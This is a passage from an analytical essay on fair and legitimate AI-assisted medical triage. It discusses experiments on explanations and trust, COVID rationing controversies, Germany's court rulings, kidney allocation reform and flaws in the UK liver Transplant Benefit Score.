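Among learners who got the shortest notice, those who were disappointed trusted the system about one standard deviation less than the others did (d = 1.01). The gap disappeared when the notice explained the method, but returned when learners also saw the raw grades (d = 1.08). The notice's effect on the gap was statistically significant but fairly small, accounting for about 7% of the variation in trust that the other factors didn't explain (partial eta squared = 0.07).

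Kizilcec concludes that an interface should offer some transparency, "not too little and not too much", but the table supports a slightly weaker claim. Going by the reported means, explaining the method raised disappointed learners' trust by about 0.6 of a standard deviation. The gap in trust between them and learners who got the grade they expected narrowed, but around two-fifths of that narrowing came from lower trust in the second group. Kizilcec treats the second group's ratings as unaffected by the notices. The groups were small, so that may be right, but the rise among disappointed learners is also less certain.

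In *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019) gave people both an explanation and outcome control, the power to appeal or change a decision after it is made. In 23 groups, 71 people shared snacks worth $1 to $5 each, which they kept. Software first divided the snacks according to how much each person valued them. Participants then saw an explanation of the software's fairness rules and a table of everyone's preferences and shares. Finally, they could change the division, first individually and then together. After each stage, they rated the division's fairness on a seven-point scale. The starting averages were already fairly high, at 5.38 for their own share and 4.79 for the group's result.

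Explaining the rules did not by itself make the division seem fairer. The table made it seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Being able to change the division made it seem fairer across the board, partly because people who tried to improve on the software's answer saw how limited the alternatives were. But every group went through the stages in the same order, and the last stage included a face-to-face discussion, so some of the gain may have come from talking to the others.

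Control of this kind is hard to give people in triage, because Farid and Greta can't both gain from a trade the way two people swapping crisps for chocolate can. The power to change the decision would have to go to someone impartial who could correct a mistake, or to the public, who could change the rule before anybody fell ill. But a hospital could let families or citizens try other rules on invented patients and see who loses under each.

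More recent work suggests that what people learn about others affects how fair their own share seems. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) asked online workers to imagine being pirates dividing treasure. The workers were more likely to think their share was fair when they could see everybody's share but not how much the others valued each item. Yet those who knew these values made fewer selfish swaps. Similarly, telling Farid's family that the other patient had a 60% chance might make his loss seem less fair to them but also make them less willing to take the ventilator from her. This is a guess based on a game about treasure, though a hospital could test it.

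*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants read a plain statement of whether an algorithm treated everyone alike, favoured historically privileged groups or favoured historically marginalised ones. People of all political leanings approved of equal treatment and condemned favouring the privileged. Opinions on favouring the marginalised differed by politics in the hiring experiment and by race in the bail experiment. Telling participants beforehand that hiring or bail was systematically unjust made no difference to these opinions. A triage rule that made allowance for kidney disease caused by poverty might well divide people in the same way, and a better letter explaining the decision would probably not resolve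 their disagreement.

None of these participants stood to lose much. They faced a disappointing course grade or the wrong snack, or read about strangers, and they usually gave their answers within minutes. A family at a hospital may be hearing about a death. The finding that explanations and procedures matter more after bad results suggests larger effects in triage, but triage is far outside the range of cases studied. Grief could just as easily outweigh the effect. The layoff studies offer some evidence that the effect persists after serious losses, but people who lose a job can look for another. The laboratory work is useful for finding ideas to try, but it is a poor basis for predicting how many families will accept a refusal.

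### Acceptance is weak evidence of justification

In Kizilcec's experiment, the same algorithm graded everyone, but average trust among disappointed learners ranged from 2.77 to 3.72 depending on the notice. Their trust therefore cannot have been a good measure of the algorithm's fairness. The notice that worked best described a correction for bias that learners could not check. It would presumably have reassured them just as well if the correction had been badly designed or never made. Learners who saw the actual grades trusted the system least. Kizilcec suggests that the extra detail confused them or drew their attention back to the disappointing result. It may also have given them something specific to disagree with.

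An explanation with no substance can still pacify people. Bobocel and Zdaniuk propose that people who lack the time or motivation to weigh an argument rely on cues, such as the speaker's expertise, the number of reasons or whether others seem convinced. They say the model still needs testing, but it fits a relative who is told at three in the morning that a validated system made the assessment. An empty explanation can make things worse if people notice that it is empty. Skarlicki, Folger and Gee gave participants bad news along with a polite message or an apology that had no substance, and these participants saw more unfairness and manipulation than those who got neither.

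A misleading explanation is harder to notice because it does have substance. The letter accurately told Farid that his 45% was too low, but it didn't mention that patients from other districts needed only 40%. His family might well have accepted that explanation. Lima and colleagues' participants condemned discriminatory rules when somebody stated them openly, but nobody told Farid's family about the lower threshold. Their acceptance would show only that the letter left out what they would have objected to.

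*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) points out that people may see a process as unfair even when it is fair by some objective standard, for example because they can't see how it works or hold anyone accountable.

### Testing an explanation

If an explanation helps people judge a decision, they should accept sound decisions more often than flawed ones. A hospital could test this by asking, say, 600 recent patients and relatives to each imagine being the family in one refusal. Half of the refusals follow the hospital's rule correctly. Researchers plant a serious flaw in the other half, such as using another patient's kidney result or misapplying the rule so that the ventilator goes to the patient with the worse chance.

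A third of the readers learn only the decision. Another third get a warm letter saying that experienced doctors used a validated system. The rest get a letter that sets out the rule, the facts with their dates, and why those facts count. For the flawed cases, the hospital must use the letter its usual process would have produced, with no hints added. These results are invented.

| What readers received | Accepted a sound decision | Accepted a flawed decision | Difference | Correct judgements |
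|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 40 of 100 | 38 of 100 | 2 points | 51% |
| Reassuring letter | 80 of 100 | 78 of 100 | 2 points | 51% |
| Letter with reasons | 70 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 46 points | 73% |

A correct judgement means accepting a sound decision or rejecting a flawed one, so guessing would score 50%. Compared with no explanation, the reassuring letter doubles acceptance but makes readers no better at spotting a flaw. A hospital that looked only at acceptance would choose this letter, because 79% of its readers accepted the decision, compared with 47% of those who got reasons. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on each letter's difference is around plus or minus 12 points, so the reassuring letter's 2-point difference could easily be chance, but the 46-point difference for the letter that gave reasons could not.

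The better letter would also bring more challenges. Suppose the hospital refuses 1,000 patients, 50 of them wrongly, and every family who rejects the decision challenges it. With the reassuring letter, 201 families would challenge, 11 of them with good cause, and 39 wronged families would accept the decision. With the letter that gives reasons, 323 would challenge, 38 of them with good cause, and 12 wronged families would accept the decision. The hospital would need enough reviewers to handle the 122 additional challenges, most of them against sound decisions.

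If readers can't tell the two kinds of case apart, the hospital should give the complete files to a few experts. If the experts find the flaw, the letter has left it out or buried it, but if they miss it too, it may show up only across many cases, like the district thresholds. The planted flaws should be ones almost everyone would recognise as flaws. An allowance for poverty would be a bad choice, because readers' answers might reflect their politics more than the quality of the letter.

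The hospital should measure comprehension separately, by asking readers which patient would get the ventilator if one of the facts changed. Asking whether they feel they understand is not enough, because in Kizilcec's study, people's ratings of their own understanding correlated so closely with their ratings of fairness and accuracy that he combined them all into the trust score.

It also matters whether people can successfully challenge a flawed decision. In the test, readers who reject a flawed decision should have to say what is wrong with it, because someone who rejects every decision would reject the flawed ones without noticing the flaws. Once the letters are in use, the hospital can compare the number of challenges that reviewers uphold with the number of errors that auditors find and no family raised. This comparison is useful because a low number of challenges could mean either that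 there are few mistakes or that the letters hide them.

The results should also be broken down by language, ethnicity, disability and education. If four-fifths of readers are fluent in the letter's language, an average difference of 46 points could come from a difference of 55 points among them and 10 among everyone else. The people the letter helps least would then also be the least likely to discover a mistake in their own case.

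Whether people say they accept a decision can depend on how they are asked. Participants in a study by Hosseini and colleagues judged their shares more favourably when asked whether the shares were acceptable than when offered a swap with someone else. A hospital should therefore ask in more than one way. It should also ask again some weeks later, including about self-blame.

*Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes how nine employees of Kiva, a nonprofit that arranges small loans, helped choose measures of fair process and fair treatment as well as fair results. The researchers chose employees because they would be acting on the measures. A hospital should also invite bereaved relatives to help choose its measures, because they know what they wanted to find out at the time and couldn't.

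## Setting and publishing the rule before the shortage

The hospital can tell Farid's family what its aim and rule were only if it settled both before he fell ill. A surge leaves no time to argue about principles. *Optimizing Scarce Resource Allocation During COVID-19* (Devereaux, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes how, early in the pandemic, San Diego County's 22 acute care hospitals agreed on a common way to triage patients. It took over 100 people three weeks of video meetings. That was quick for such work, but a patient who can't breathe may need a ventilator within minutes.

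A rule chosen in advance is also easier to defend to the people who lose under it, because most of them stood to gain from it when the hospital adopted it. Once Farid and Greta are both in the building, any argument for a rule is also an argument for one of them, and Farid's family could reasonably suspect that the hospital chose its rule to suit Greta. Writing for a national commission in *Israeli Position Paper* (2020), Steinberg, Levy-Lahad and colleagues add that rules set by society make doctors' decisions more uniform and help the public trust them, though they grant that no rule can cover every case.

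Choosing the rule early does nothing for people who already know they will rank near the bottom, such as the woman with severe lung disease, but publishing it early lets them challenge it while a change could still save their lives. Many of the people who challenged COVID rationing plans were in roughly her position.

### Four conditions for a legitimate rule

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed accountability for reasonableness in the 1990s, while studying how American health insurers decided which new treatments to cover. They thought that people who disagree about the right rule may still agree on what makes the process for choosing one legitimate.

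| Condition | What Daniels and Sabin require | Task for whoever runs an AI triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The rule rests on reasons that fair-minded people would accept as bearing on how to meet needs with limited resources. | Write down why the system predicts this outcome, why it uses each input, and why the prediction should set the order. |
| Publicity | Anyone can find the rule and the reasons for it. | Publish both in language patients can read, with the date each version came into use. |
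| Appeal and revision | People can challenge decisions, and the institution changes the rule when new evidence or arguments call for it. | Name someone who can overrule the score in time to matter, and set dates for reviewing the model. |
| Enforcement | Somebody makes sure that the other three conditions hold. | Give an outside body access to the model and the records, and the power to suspend the system. |

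The relevance condition is harder to meet with machine learning than with a formula that a committee wrote, because developers usually keep an input if it makes the predictions more accurate. Home address might improve accuracy, and that may be reason enough for the developer to use it, but a family would still want to know why living in their district should count against them. If nobody can explain why, the input should be removed.

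Appeals are hard to fit into a surge. The Israeli commission wanted doctors to tell patients or relatives about an adverse decision, but it gave families "no right to oppose" one. San Diego's plan allowed an appeal when staff had departed from the approved process, and a clinician could ask for a new assessment if the medical facts had changed. Limiting challenges during a shortage to these grounds seems reasonable, but only if people had a real chance to contest the principles beforehand.

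None of the four conditions determines who takes part in choosing the rule. A committee of doctors could satisfy all of them, at least on paper, without speaking to any patients. In 2005, Gibson, Martin and Singer, who studied how hospitals set priorities, proposed a fifth condition called empowerment. Under this condition, institutions should reduce the differences in power between the people involved. The reaction to COVID rationing plans suggests that the four conditions were incomplete.

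### Objections to the criteria

On 28 March 2020, the Office for Civil Rights at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reminded hospitals that civil rights law still applied in the pandemic. Over the next 14 months, it worked with several states to change their crisis standards of care. HHS described three of the results in *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020), *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020) and *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020). For Arizona, Becker's Hospital Review's *Arizona revises crisis standards of care after federal complaint* reports the complaint, and *Civil Rights Groups Secure Federal Approval of Revised Crisis Standards of Care*, a statement from The Arc, one of the groups involved, lists the changes.

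| State and date of resolution | What the complainants objected to | What the state changed |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama, 8 April 2020 | Criteria from 2010 that allegedly let hospitals deny ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia" | Took the criteria off its websites, agreed to declare them not in effect, and promised no similar exclusions or age cut-offs in future |
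| Tennessee, 26 June 2020 | Alleged exclusion of people with advanced neuromuscular disease, metastatic cancer, traumatic brain injury or dementia | Removed exclusions by diagnosis, replaced long-term life expectancy with the risk of imminent death, and told hospitals to adjust the survival score for disability where necessary |
| Utah, 20 August 2020 | Alleged exclusion of people with cystic fibrosis, dementia or other disabilities, and scoring tools that marked people down for conditions unrelated to surviving COVID | Made similar changes to Tennessee's, and barred staff from steering patients into refusing treatment |
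| Arizona, 25 May 2021 | Standards that allegedly discriminated against older people, people of colour and disabled people | Limited decisions to short-term survival, banned exclusions by diagnosis, and required adjustments to the score |

Tennessee, Utah and Arizona also stopped hospitals from taking a ventilator a patient already used at home and giving it to somebody else. HHS made no finding of liability in Alabama, Tennessee or Utah, so these outcomes show what the states were willing to change rather than what a court would have ordered.

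Exclusions by diagnosis were the easiest problem to spot, because the plans named the diagnoses. The argument over how far ahead to predict matters more for AI. In guidance from February 2022, HHS reasoned that survival long after discharge is hard to predict, has little to do with whether treatment works in the emergency, and tends to screen out disabled people when used as a criterion. It accepted giving lower priority to patients likely to die in the short term even with aggressive treatment. A developer who trained a model to predict five-year survival, perhaps because patients care about it, would therefore be using a target that HHS thought hospitals should not use.

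A score can also count a disability as illness. HHS gave the example of the Glasgow Coma Scale, which partly measures whether a patient speaks comprehensibly and determines the brain grade in SOFA. Suppose a woman with cerebral palsy is fully alert, but staff record her usual speech as incomprehensible sounds. She gets 12 out of 15 on the coma scale, which adds 2 points to her SOFA score. If her other organs add 6 points, her total is 8 instead of 6, which moves her from the first tier to the second under New York's rule. HHS wanted hospitals to leave symptoms of existing conditions like hers out of the score.

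England had the same problem with frailty. In March 2020, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance to the health service, told hospitals in its *COVID-19 rapid guideline* (2020) to "assess all adults for frailty" on admission using the Clinical Frailty Scale. The scale runs from 1 (very fit) to 9 (terminally ill) and depends heavily on how much help a person needs with daily life. NICE's flowchart separated patients who scored below 5 from those who scored 5 or more before the step on whether critical care was appropriate. An autistic adult in good physical health who needs help with shopping and washing could easily score 5 or more and be disadvantaged as a result.

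The National Autistic Society objected on 23 March, in an email headed *Important clarification re: rapid guideline on critical care*. Two days later, according to its change log, NICE amended the guideline to say that doctors should use the scale only as part of a holistic assessment, and should not use it for younger people or for people with stable long-term disabilities, learning disabilities or autism. NICE amended the flowchart to match on 31 March.

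Accounts differ on why NICE moved so fast. Hodge Jones & Allen's *NICE amends Covid-19 critical care guideline after judicial review challenge* credits the firm's own threat to sue. NICE said it was reflecting new advice from the health service's frailty specialists. Both could be true, and the specialists were probably responding to the same outcry.

NICE asked for an individualised assessment in place of the scale, as HHS did in the United States. This avoids the scale's problem, but two doctors may assess the same patient differently, and nobody can publish in advance what they will decide. The following year, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted that a frailty scale can make decisions faster and more consistent, but worried that people who need daily help would look frailer than they are. A predictive model that uses more facts about each patient might do better than a crude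 scale or a doctor's unaided judgement. But it could also learn from past records that people who need help with washing die sooner, when that link might come from the care they received. Having many inputs does not by itself mean that a model assesses people individually.

### Finding out which rule applied

A more common problem than secrecy was that people could find a rule but could not tell whether hospitals would follow it. People rarely complained that the plans were secret, and advocates could object to them because they had read them.

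Alabama had released new guidelines on 28 February 2020, but the 2010 criteria were still on some state web pages, and HHS could not tell whether any of them still applied. In Tennessee, the plan surprised even the governor's office, which had inherited it. The governor soon said that his administration did not intend to use it (Associated Press, 2020). In a letter published by Disability Rights Arizona, advocates objected to leaving the criteria to a state advisory committee or, worse in their view, to individual hospitals. They wanted one version that applied everywhere.

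An uncertain rule can do harm even if nobody uses it. The Salt Lake Tribune (2020) reported that Utah's leaders had not announced a ventilator shortage, but a lawyer at the Utah Disability Law Center said her client's fear of being refused treatment was "very real". Someone who expects a hospital to turn him away may also put off going.

Software makes this confusion more likely. A supplier may update a model every few months, and one hospital may run the new version while another runs the old one. Unless each hospital publishes which version it uses and when it started using it, a patient could read the wrong rule.

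### Who had a say

In some cases, people objected less to a rule's content than to who had written it. NICE acknowledged that it had been unable to follow its usual process for developing guidance. San Diego's committee included clergy and representatives of homeless residents and veterans, and the Israeli commission had 26 members drawn from medicine, law, ethics, social work and three religions. Neither group's published list of members' fields includes disability.

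Asking people late, or only through official channels, may not help much. On 6 March 2020, the Italian society of intensive care doctors published what were probably the world's first COVID rationing recommendations. *The Italian document* (Riccioni, Ingravallo and colleagues, 2021) describes the national rules that replaced them. Experts in intensive care, law and legal medicine drafted these rules, then opened them to public consultation for three weeks that autumn. Around 300 professional societies could take part, as could patients' associations, churches and universities. Eight organisations responded, and others sent eight emails. Average agreement with each statement was at least 4.1 out of 5, although one association of critical care nurses strongly rejected the statements on triage. The drafters changed some of the wording but none of the content.

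The high agreement is weak evidence of what Italians thought, because so few people responded and most of those who did were professionals. It would be more useful to know which groups the rules would give lower priority, and whether anyone had asked those groups for their views.

By the summer of 2020, nine disabled people in Germany had complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that parliament had passed no law on triage. Doctors' associations had issued their own guidance instead. *Decisions on the allocation of intensive care resources* (Marckmann, Neitzke and colleagues, 2020) gave priority to patients more likely to survive their current illness and ruled out decisions based on age or disability, but it also listed frailty and severe existing illness as signs of poor prospects. Eight medical and ethics societies took part, none of them an organisation of disabled people. The complainants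 argued that only a debate in parliament would give people like them any influence.

The Court ruled in favour of eight of the nine complainants on 16 December 2021, in *Risks of disadvantages for persons with disabilities in triage situations*. It accepted ranking patients by their chance of surviving the acute illness. But it objected to ranking them by how long they would live afterwards, because people whose disability shortened their lives, or whom doctors merely assumed would die sooner, would regularly lose. The guidance did not clearly separate the two criteria, and it left "frailty" undefined. The Court required Parliament to act as soon as possible, but let it choose among measures such as fixing criteria, requiring several doctors to agree and training staff.

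Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Protection Against Infection Act, which Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) summarises. Doctors could consider only the current and short-term probability of survival. Two doctors, each with at least two years' intensive care experience, generally had to examine the patients independently and agree. Nobody could take treatment away from one patient to give it to another.

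This time doctors complained that the law interfered with their freedom to practise. In a decision of 23 September 2025, published on 4 November, the Court declared section 5c void from the start because the states, not the federal parliament, had the power to regulate triage. Two of the eight judges dissented. The Court did not decide whether the criteria themselves were acceptable, and the duty to protect disabled people that it had announced in 2021 still stood.

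The Bremen medical chamber welcomed the ruling in *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). Two days after the ruling was published, the disability commissioners of the federal and state governments called on the states to agree on uniform rules, in *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025). *Schutzpflicht mit 16 Adressaten* (2025), published on Verfassungsblog, criticized the judges for first telling the legislature that it had failed in its duty and then, four years later, that it was not the responsible legislature. A hospital buying triage software could make a similar mistake if the supplier picks the target variable and no public body or hospital board adopts it. A family could then reasonably ask who had the authority to make that choice.

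### What people choose when they deliberate

Maryland residents were asked how to allocate scarce ventilators well before COVID. Daugherty Biddison and colleagues held 15 half-day forums across the state with 324 people, which they describe in *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (2018). Some forums were for the general public and others for health and disaster workers. Participants met in small groups led by trained facilitators to discuss six principles for allocating ventilators, and filled in surveys before and after.

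Participants favoured giving priority to people likely to survive in the short term and to people likely to live long afterwards, but they did not want these to be the only considerations. They differed most from expert guidance on taking people off ventilators. Ethicists commonly treat stopping ventilation as morally equivalent to never starting it, but many participants did not.

The Israeli commission agreed unanimously on its principles but split about evenly on whether doctors could remove a ventilator from a patient with little chance of survival, and it postponed the decision. Germany's doctors applied the same criteria to starting and stopping treatment, while its parliament forbade taking treatment from one patient to give it to another. An AI system makes the question more pressing because it could rescore everyone on a ventilator every few minutes, and a patient might lose his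 ventilator to a new arrival with a slightly better prognosis. Whoever runs the system should decide before a shortage whether it may reassign ventilators this way, and tell patients when they are admitted.

Public forums are good for learning which reasons people find relevant, but they can't settle whether a rule wrongs a minority. Participants wanted long-term survival to count, and Maryland's plan reflects that by giving extra points for conditions likely to kill within a year. HHS later told hospitals to consider only survival to discharge or shortly after. A group of 324 people who resemble the population would include few with advanced neuromuscular disease, and the others could outvote them without noticing. But on Scanlon's test, the strength of a person's objection does not depend on how many people share it.

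### Eleven years to change the kidney rule

The United States redesigned its system for allocating kidneys between 2003 and 2014, with repeated rounds of public debate. Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020) describes the process, drawing on research by David Robinson, who read the policy documents and interviewed ten experts. Under the old rules, a young donor's kidney might go to an elderly patient who would die well before it stopped working, while a young patient might get an old kidney and later need another.

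An early proposal in 2008 would have maximised the years of life gained from transplants, which would have disadvantaged all older patients. The next, the 20/80 proposal, would have reserved the best fifth of kidneys for the patients expected to live longest and matched the rest to recipients within 15 years of the donor's age. The federal government objected that this used age too explicitly and broke the Age Discrimination Act.

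Public comments supported the objection. One patient with polycystic kidney disease pointed out that healthy habits had kept their kidneys working for longer, so a rule favouring the young would penalise this effort with a lower place on the list. Participation can reveal problems like this, which a statistician calculating the life-years a rule gains may not notice.

The final system dropped age-matching for most kidneys. It still offered the best fifth of kidneys first to the patients expected to live longest, with age as one of four predictors alongside diabetes, time on dialysis and previous transplants. It allocated most of the others largely by waiting time. (Stanford HAI's account reverses this, with waiting time deciding who gets the best fifth.) HHS's *Civil Rights and COVID-19* explains the general test for using age explicitly in programmes that receive federal funds. The programme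 must prove that age is a reasonably good proxy for something it needs to know and can't practically measure in each person. That might be hard to prove when a model already has detailed test results for every patient.

The debate also largely overlooked the boundaries of the areas within which donated organs were offered first, although waiting times could differ up to twentyfold between them. People argued about age instead, as they mostly argue about the parts of a rule that its designers present as open to argument. The boundaries got more attention only after a New York woman who needed a lung sued in 2017, because a lung from just across the state line in New Jersey would have gone to a less urgent patient there.

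The delay also harmed patients. In a 2014 simulation of the new kidney policy, Israni and colleagues projected that it would raise the median life of a transplanted kidney from about 8.8 years to about 9.1. With around 11,000 transplants from deceased donors a year, a gain of three months each means that roughly 2,700 years of kidney function were lost for every year the old rule stayed in force. This estimate is rough because it applies a difference in medians to every patient. Participation also didn't cause all of the delay, since the legal objection would have stopped the 20/80 proposal anyway. But patients who died or went back on dialysis in the meantime also lost out, and they could not be consulted about the delay.

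A hospital facing a possible epidemic could adopt a provisional rule quickly, as San Diego did, and give it an expiry date. Deliberation could then continue without leaving patients under no rule or a bad one. San Diego's planners tested their rule on five invented cases in online exercises, each with more than 70 participants, and found a problem in the protocol that a small change could fix.

### What to publish

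The table sets out what a published rule for an AI system should contain. The examples describe an invented ventilator score.

| Contents | Example |
|---|---|
| Aim and starting point | To save as many patients as possible. The rule applies only once the regional health authority declares that no hospital has a free ventilator. |
| Target variable | Death in hospital or within 30 days of discharge, for patients on a ventilator. The model does not predict quality of life or longer survival. |
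| Inputs | Each of the 24 inputs, with the reason it bears on short-term survival. The model does not use home address. |
| From score to decision | The patient with the best predicted chance goes first. A lottery decides between patients within five percentage points of each other. Nobody loses a ventilator already in use. |
| Adjustments | Staff judge speech and movement against what is usual for the patient. |
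| Known losers | Which groups end up in the lowest priority group more often than others, how much more often, and why the hospital thinks this is acceptable. |
| Authors | Who chose the target variable, who approved the rule, whom they consulted, and which objections they rejected. |
| Version and review | Version 2, in use since 3 March. The hospital reviews it every six months and has withdrawn version 1. |
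| Challenges | Whom to contact about a wrong fact, a misuse of the rule or the rule itself. |

Documents alone won't be enough for most people. Robinson had access to many, but a few minutes' conversation with an insider changed how he saw the kidney system. The hospital should therefore also name someone who will answer questions.

When a hospital publishes its triage rule, it will be most tempted to leave out which groups are known to lose out. It can identify these groups by applying the rule to past patients, as Wunsch and colleagues did. Suppose it tests the score on 2,000 people who all received a ventilator, and 200 of them (10%) fall into the lowest group. Of the 100 patients with a neuromuscular disease, 30 (30%) fall into that group. They are three times as likely to be there as patients overall, but this doesn't prove the score is unfair, because the disease may make survival less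 likely. But suppose 15 of those 30 patients survived (50%), compared with 45 of the other 170 in the lowest group (26%). This suggests that the score underestimates the chances of people with the disease. The hospital should correct the score before using it. If a shortage arrives first, it should publish the error and tell triage staff how to allow for it.

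## Checking that the score does what its stated purpose says

A hospital can publish its aim and its rule and still give people a false reason, because the rule may not serve the aim. Suppose a doctor tells Farid's family that the ventilator went to the patient more likely to survive, but the developers had trained the model to predict length of stay, which was easier to get from the records. The doctor believes the reason, but it is untrue. This can happen when one group writes down a purpose, another picks a target variable that looks close enough, and nobody checks which patients the difference affects.

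The UK's scheme for allocating livers is a well-documented case, partly because its managers publish so much about it.

### What the Transplant Benefit Score predicts

NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the UK, introduced the scheme in March 2018. Before then, a donated liver usually went first to a regional transplant centre, which chose the patient. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's web page *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the change was meant to give each liver to the patient on a national list who would benefit most, and so increase the years of life gained from transplants and reduce deaths on the waiting list.

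NHS Blood and Transplant's November 2021 methods paper, also headed *National Liver Offering Scheme*, defines the Transplant Benefit Score as a patient's estimated five-year survival after a transplant with the particular liver on offer, minus their estimated five-year survival on the waiting list. A computer calculates this score for every compatible patient and ranks the patients from highest to lowest. If the first patient or their doctors turn the liver down, the next patient gets the offer.

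"Five-year survival" could mean the chance of being alive in five years' time or the average time lived during those five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, describe it as the chance, but they also put the typical figure after a transplant at about 4.5 years, which fits the average. On that reading, if S₁(t) is the chance of surviving t years without a transplant and S₂(t) is the chance with one,

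score = ∫₀⁵ S₂(t) dt − ∫₀⁵ S₁(t) dt.

Neither version counts anything that happens after the fifth year.

The current policy, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 22 inputs to the score, down from 28 in the original. Sixteen describe the patient, including age, disease and blood results, and six describe the donor, including age and cause of death. The score covers only livers from donors who died after brain death, about half of the total. One in ten of those that reach the main adult list, chosen at random, go to patients ranked by waiting time instead of by score. Doctors at regional centres still decide who gets most of the other half.

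The predictions come from two statistical models, each with separate versions for patients with and without liver cancer. Both are Cox models, which are standard for survival data. They start from a typical survival curve and raise or lower the risk according to the facts about each patient.

Predicting survival without a transplant is hard because the sickest patients in the records tended to get livers, and nobody knows how long they would have lived otherwise. The statisticians tried to correct for this by reweighting the patients who stayed on the list. They also had little data beyond two years, since few people wait that long. For the 2021 update, they used other registries to help estimate a survival curve.

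The model does not predict survival after a transplant well. For patients without cancer, NHS Blood and Transplant reported a C-statistic (the equivalent of the AUC for survival times, with 0.5 again meaning chance) of 0.62 for the original model and about 0.60 for the updated ones.

The two models count different events. The first predicts time until death or until a patient becomes too ill to stay on the list, while the second predicts time until death or the failure of the new liver. A patient who lost the new liver after two years and then lived for decades with another would count as a two-year survivor. This probably matters much less than the five-year limit, but it also makes "how long you would live" an inaccurate description of the calculation.

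### How a five-year limit reverses the order

Suppose that Hana, who is 28, and Ivor, who is 62, both match the same liver. All the figures are invented.

| | Hana, 28 | Ivor, 62 |
|---|---|---|
| Average years left without a transplant | 4 | 1.5 |
| Average years left with this liver | 35 | 15 |
| **Lifetime gain** | **31** | **13.5** |
| Average years lived in the next five without a transplant | 2.9 | 1.4 |
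| Average years lived in the next five with this liver | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| **Gain within five years** | **1.8** | **2.8** |

Hana would gain more than twice as many years as Ivor, but he comes first because the score leaves out 29 of the 31 years she would gain. Hana would live 20 years longer than Ivor with the liver, but the limit reduces this difference to half a year in the score. Their scores therefore differ mainly because of how long each would live without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues likewise think the real score mostly measures need, even though its designers justified it as an improvement on ranking by need.

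Ivor may still be the right choice. He will probably die soon without this liver, and Hana has a better chance of living until another one comes along. A transplant service could defend the choice to Hana by citing a sickest-first rule, but it would need to defend that rule too, and it could not truthfully tell her that Ivor had more life to gain. And if another patient like Ivor joins the list every week, Hana will keep being passed over until she is as ill as he was, or too ill for surgery.

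In 2015, three years before the scheme started, a patient group warned that the five-year limit "in effect diminishes the benefits for younger patients" and that the proposal did not recognise how many more years a younger person loses by dying (quoted by Narayanan and colleagues). The designers had chosen five years because they had no data from longer follow-up. That is an understandable reason for starting with a five-year model, but it could not be given to Hana as a reason for ignoring the rest of her life. The score still had the limit after its revision in 2022.

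She might look for the five-year limit in the NHS Blood and Transplant policy, but its section on the score doesn't mention it either. The section lists every input and describes the score as the difference between expected survival with and without the transplant. A set of questions and answers for patients from the British Liver Trust, a charity, is clearer. It says that the scheme compares people's chances of being alive in five years. But just above that, it describes the goal as giving livers to those who would gain the most extra days of life, and a reader could easily take the two for the same thing.

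Narayanan and colleagues suspect that officials publicise inputs because they think unfairness would show there. Someone checking the list for anything objectionable would probably pick out age. But even if all the inputs were medically relevant, as most of these are, the score could still favour the wrong people because of what it predicts.

### When cancer seemed to help patients survive

The original score had a second fault that was harder to see. If two patients on the list differed only in that one had liver cancer, the model predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. Patients with cancer therefore looked less in need, and for about the first three years the score rarely put them at the top.

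Narayanan and colleagues compare this with an older model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as being at lower risk. The pattern in the data was real, but it existed because hospitals sent those patients straight to intensive care. The liver result probably arose because the two versions of the waiting-list model were built on data from different groups of people, and the patients with cancer may have been healthier in other respects. Each version could look reasonable by itself, so the absurd result appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both.

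The 2021 methods paper suggests another possible cause. Death rates on the list varied from year to year, so the models included the year each patient joined. For new patients, the original score used the first year in each dataset, which was 2006 for people without cancer and 2009 for people with it. According to the published estimates, the risk of death for the first group was higher in 2006 than in any of the other six years, while the risk for the second group was lower in 2009 than in 2010 or 2011. The score may therefore have overstated the risk for new patients without cancer and understated it for some of those with cancer. NHS Blood and Transplant does not say this, but its statisticians found that the choice of year shifted the survival curves a great deal.

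A working group set up in November 2019 ran 14 simulations to choose a replacement. Each simulation reallocated 559 livers among 1,194 patients who had been on the list in 2018–19, using a different version of the models. The group's main measures were deaths and removals from the list by type of disease, how often a patient with cancer came first, and total years of life. They did not include the age of the patients who were allocated livers. This looks like a missed opportunity, because the patient group's warning was by then at least four years old, although a team trying to repair one fault will naturally measure that fault.

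The revised score, in use from 4 October 2022, seems to have lowered some patients' priority because they were in hospital. In the updated estimates for patients without cancer, inpatients had a 45% lower rate of death or removal from the list than otherwise similar patients, and a 20% higher rate of death or liver failure after a transplant. Both differences would lower a patient's score, so being admitted to hospital could move someone down the list. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that officials set this factor to zero on 23 May 2023. The review mentions a committee discussion but gives no other reason, though the estimates suggest that this effect was why. The 2025 policy still lists inpatient status among the score's inputs.

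### The evidence on age

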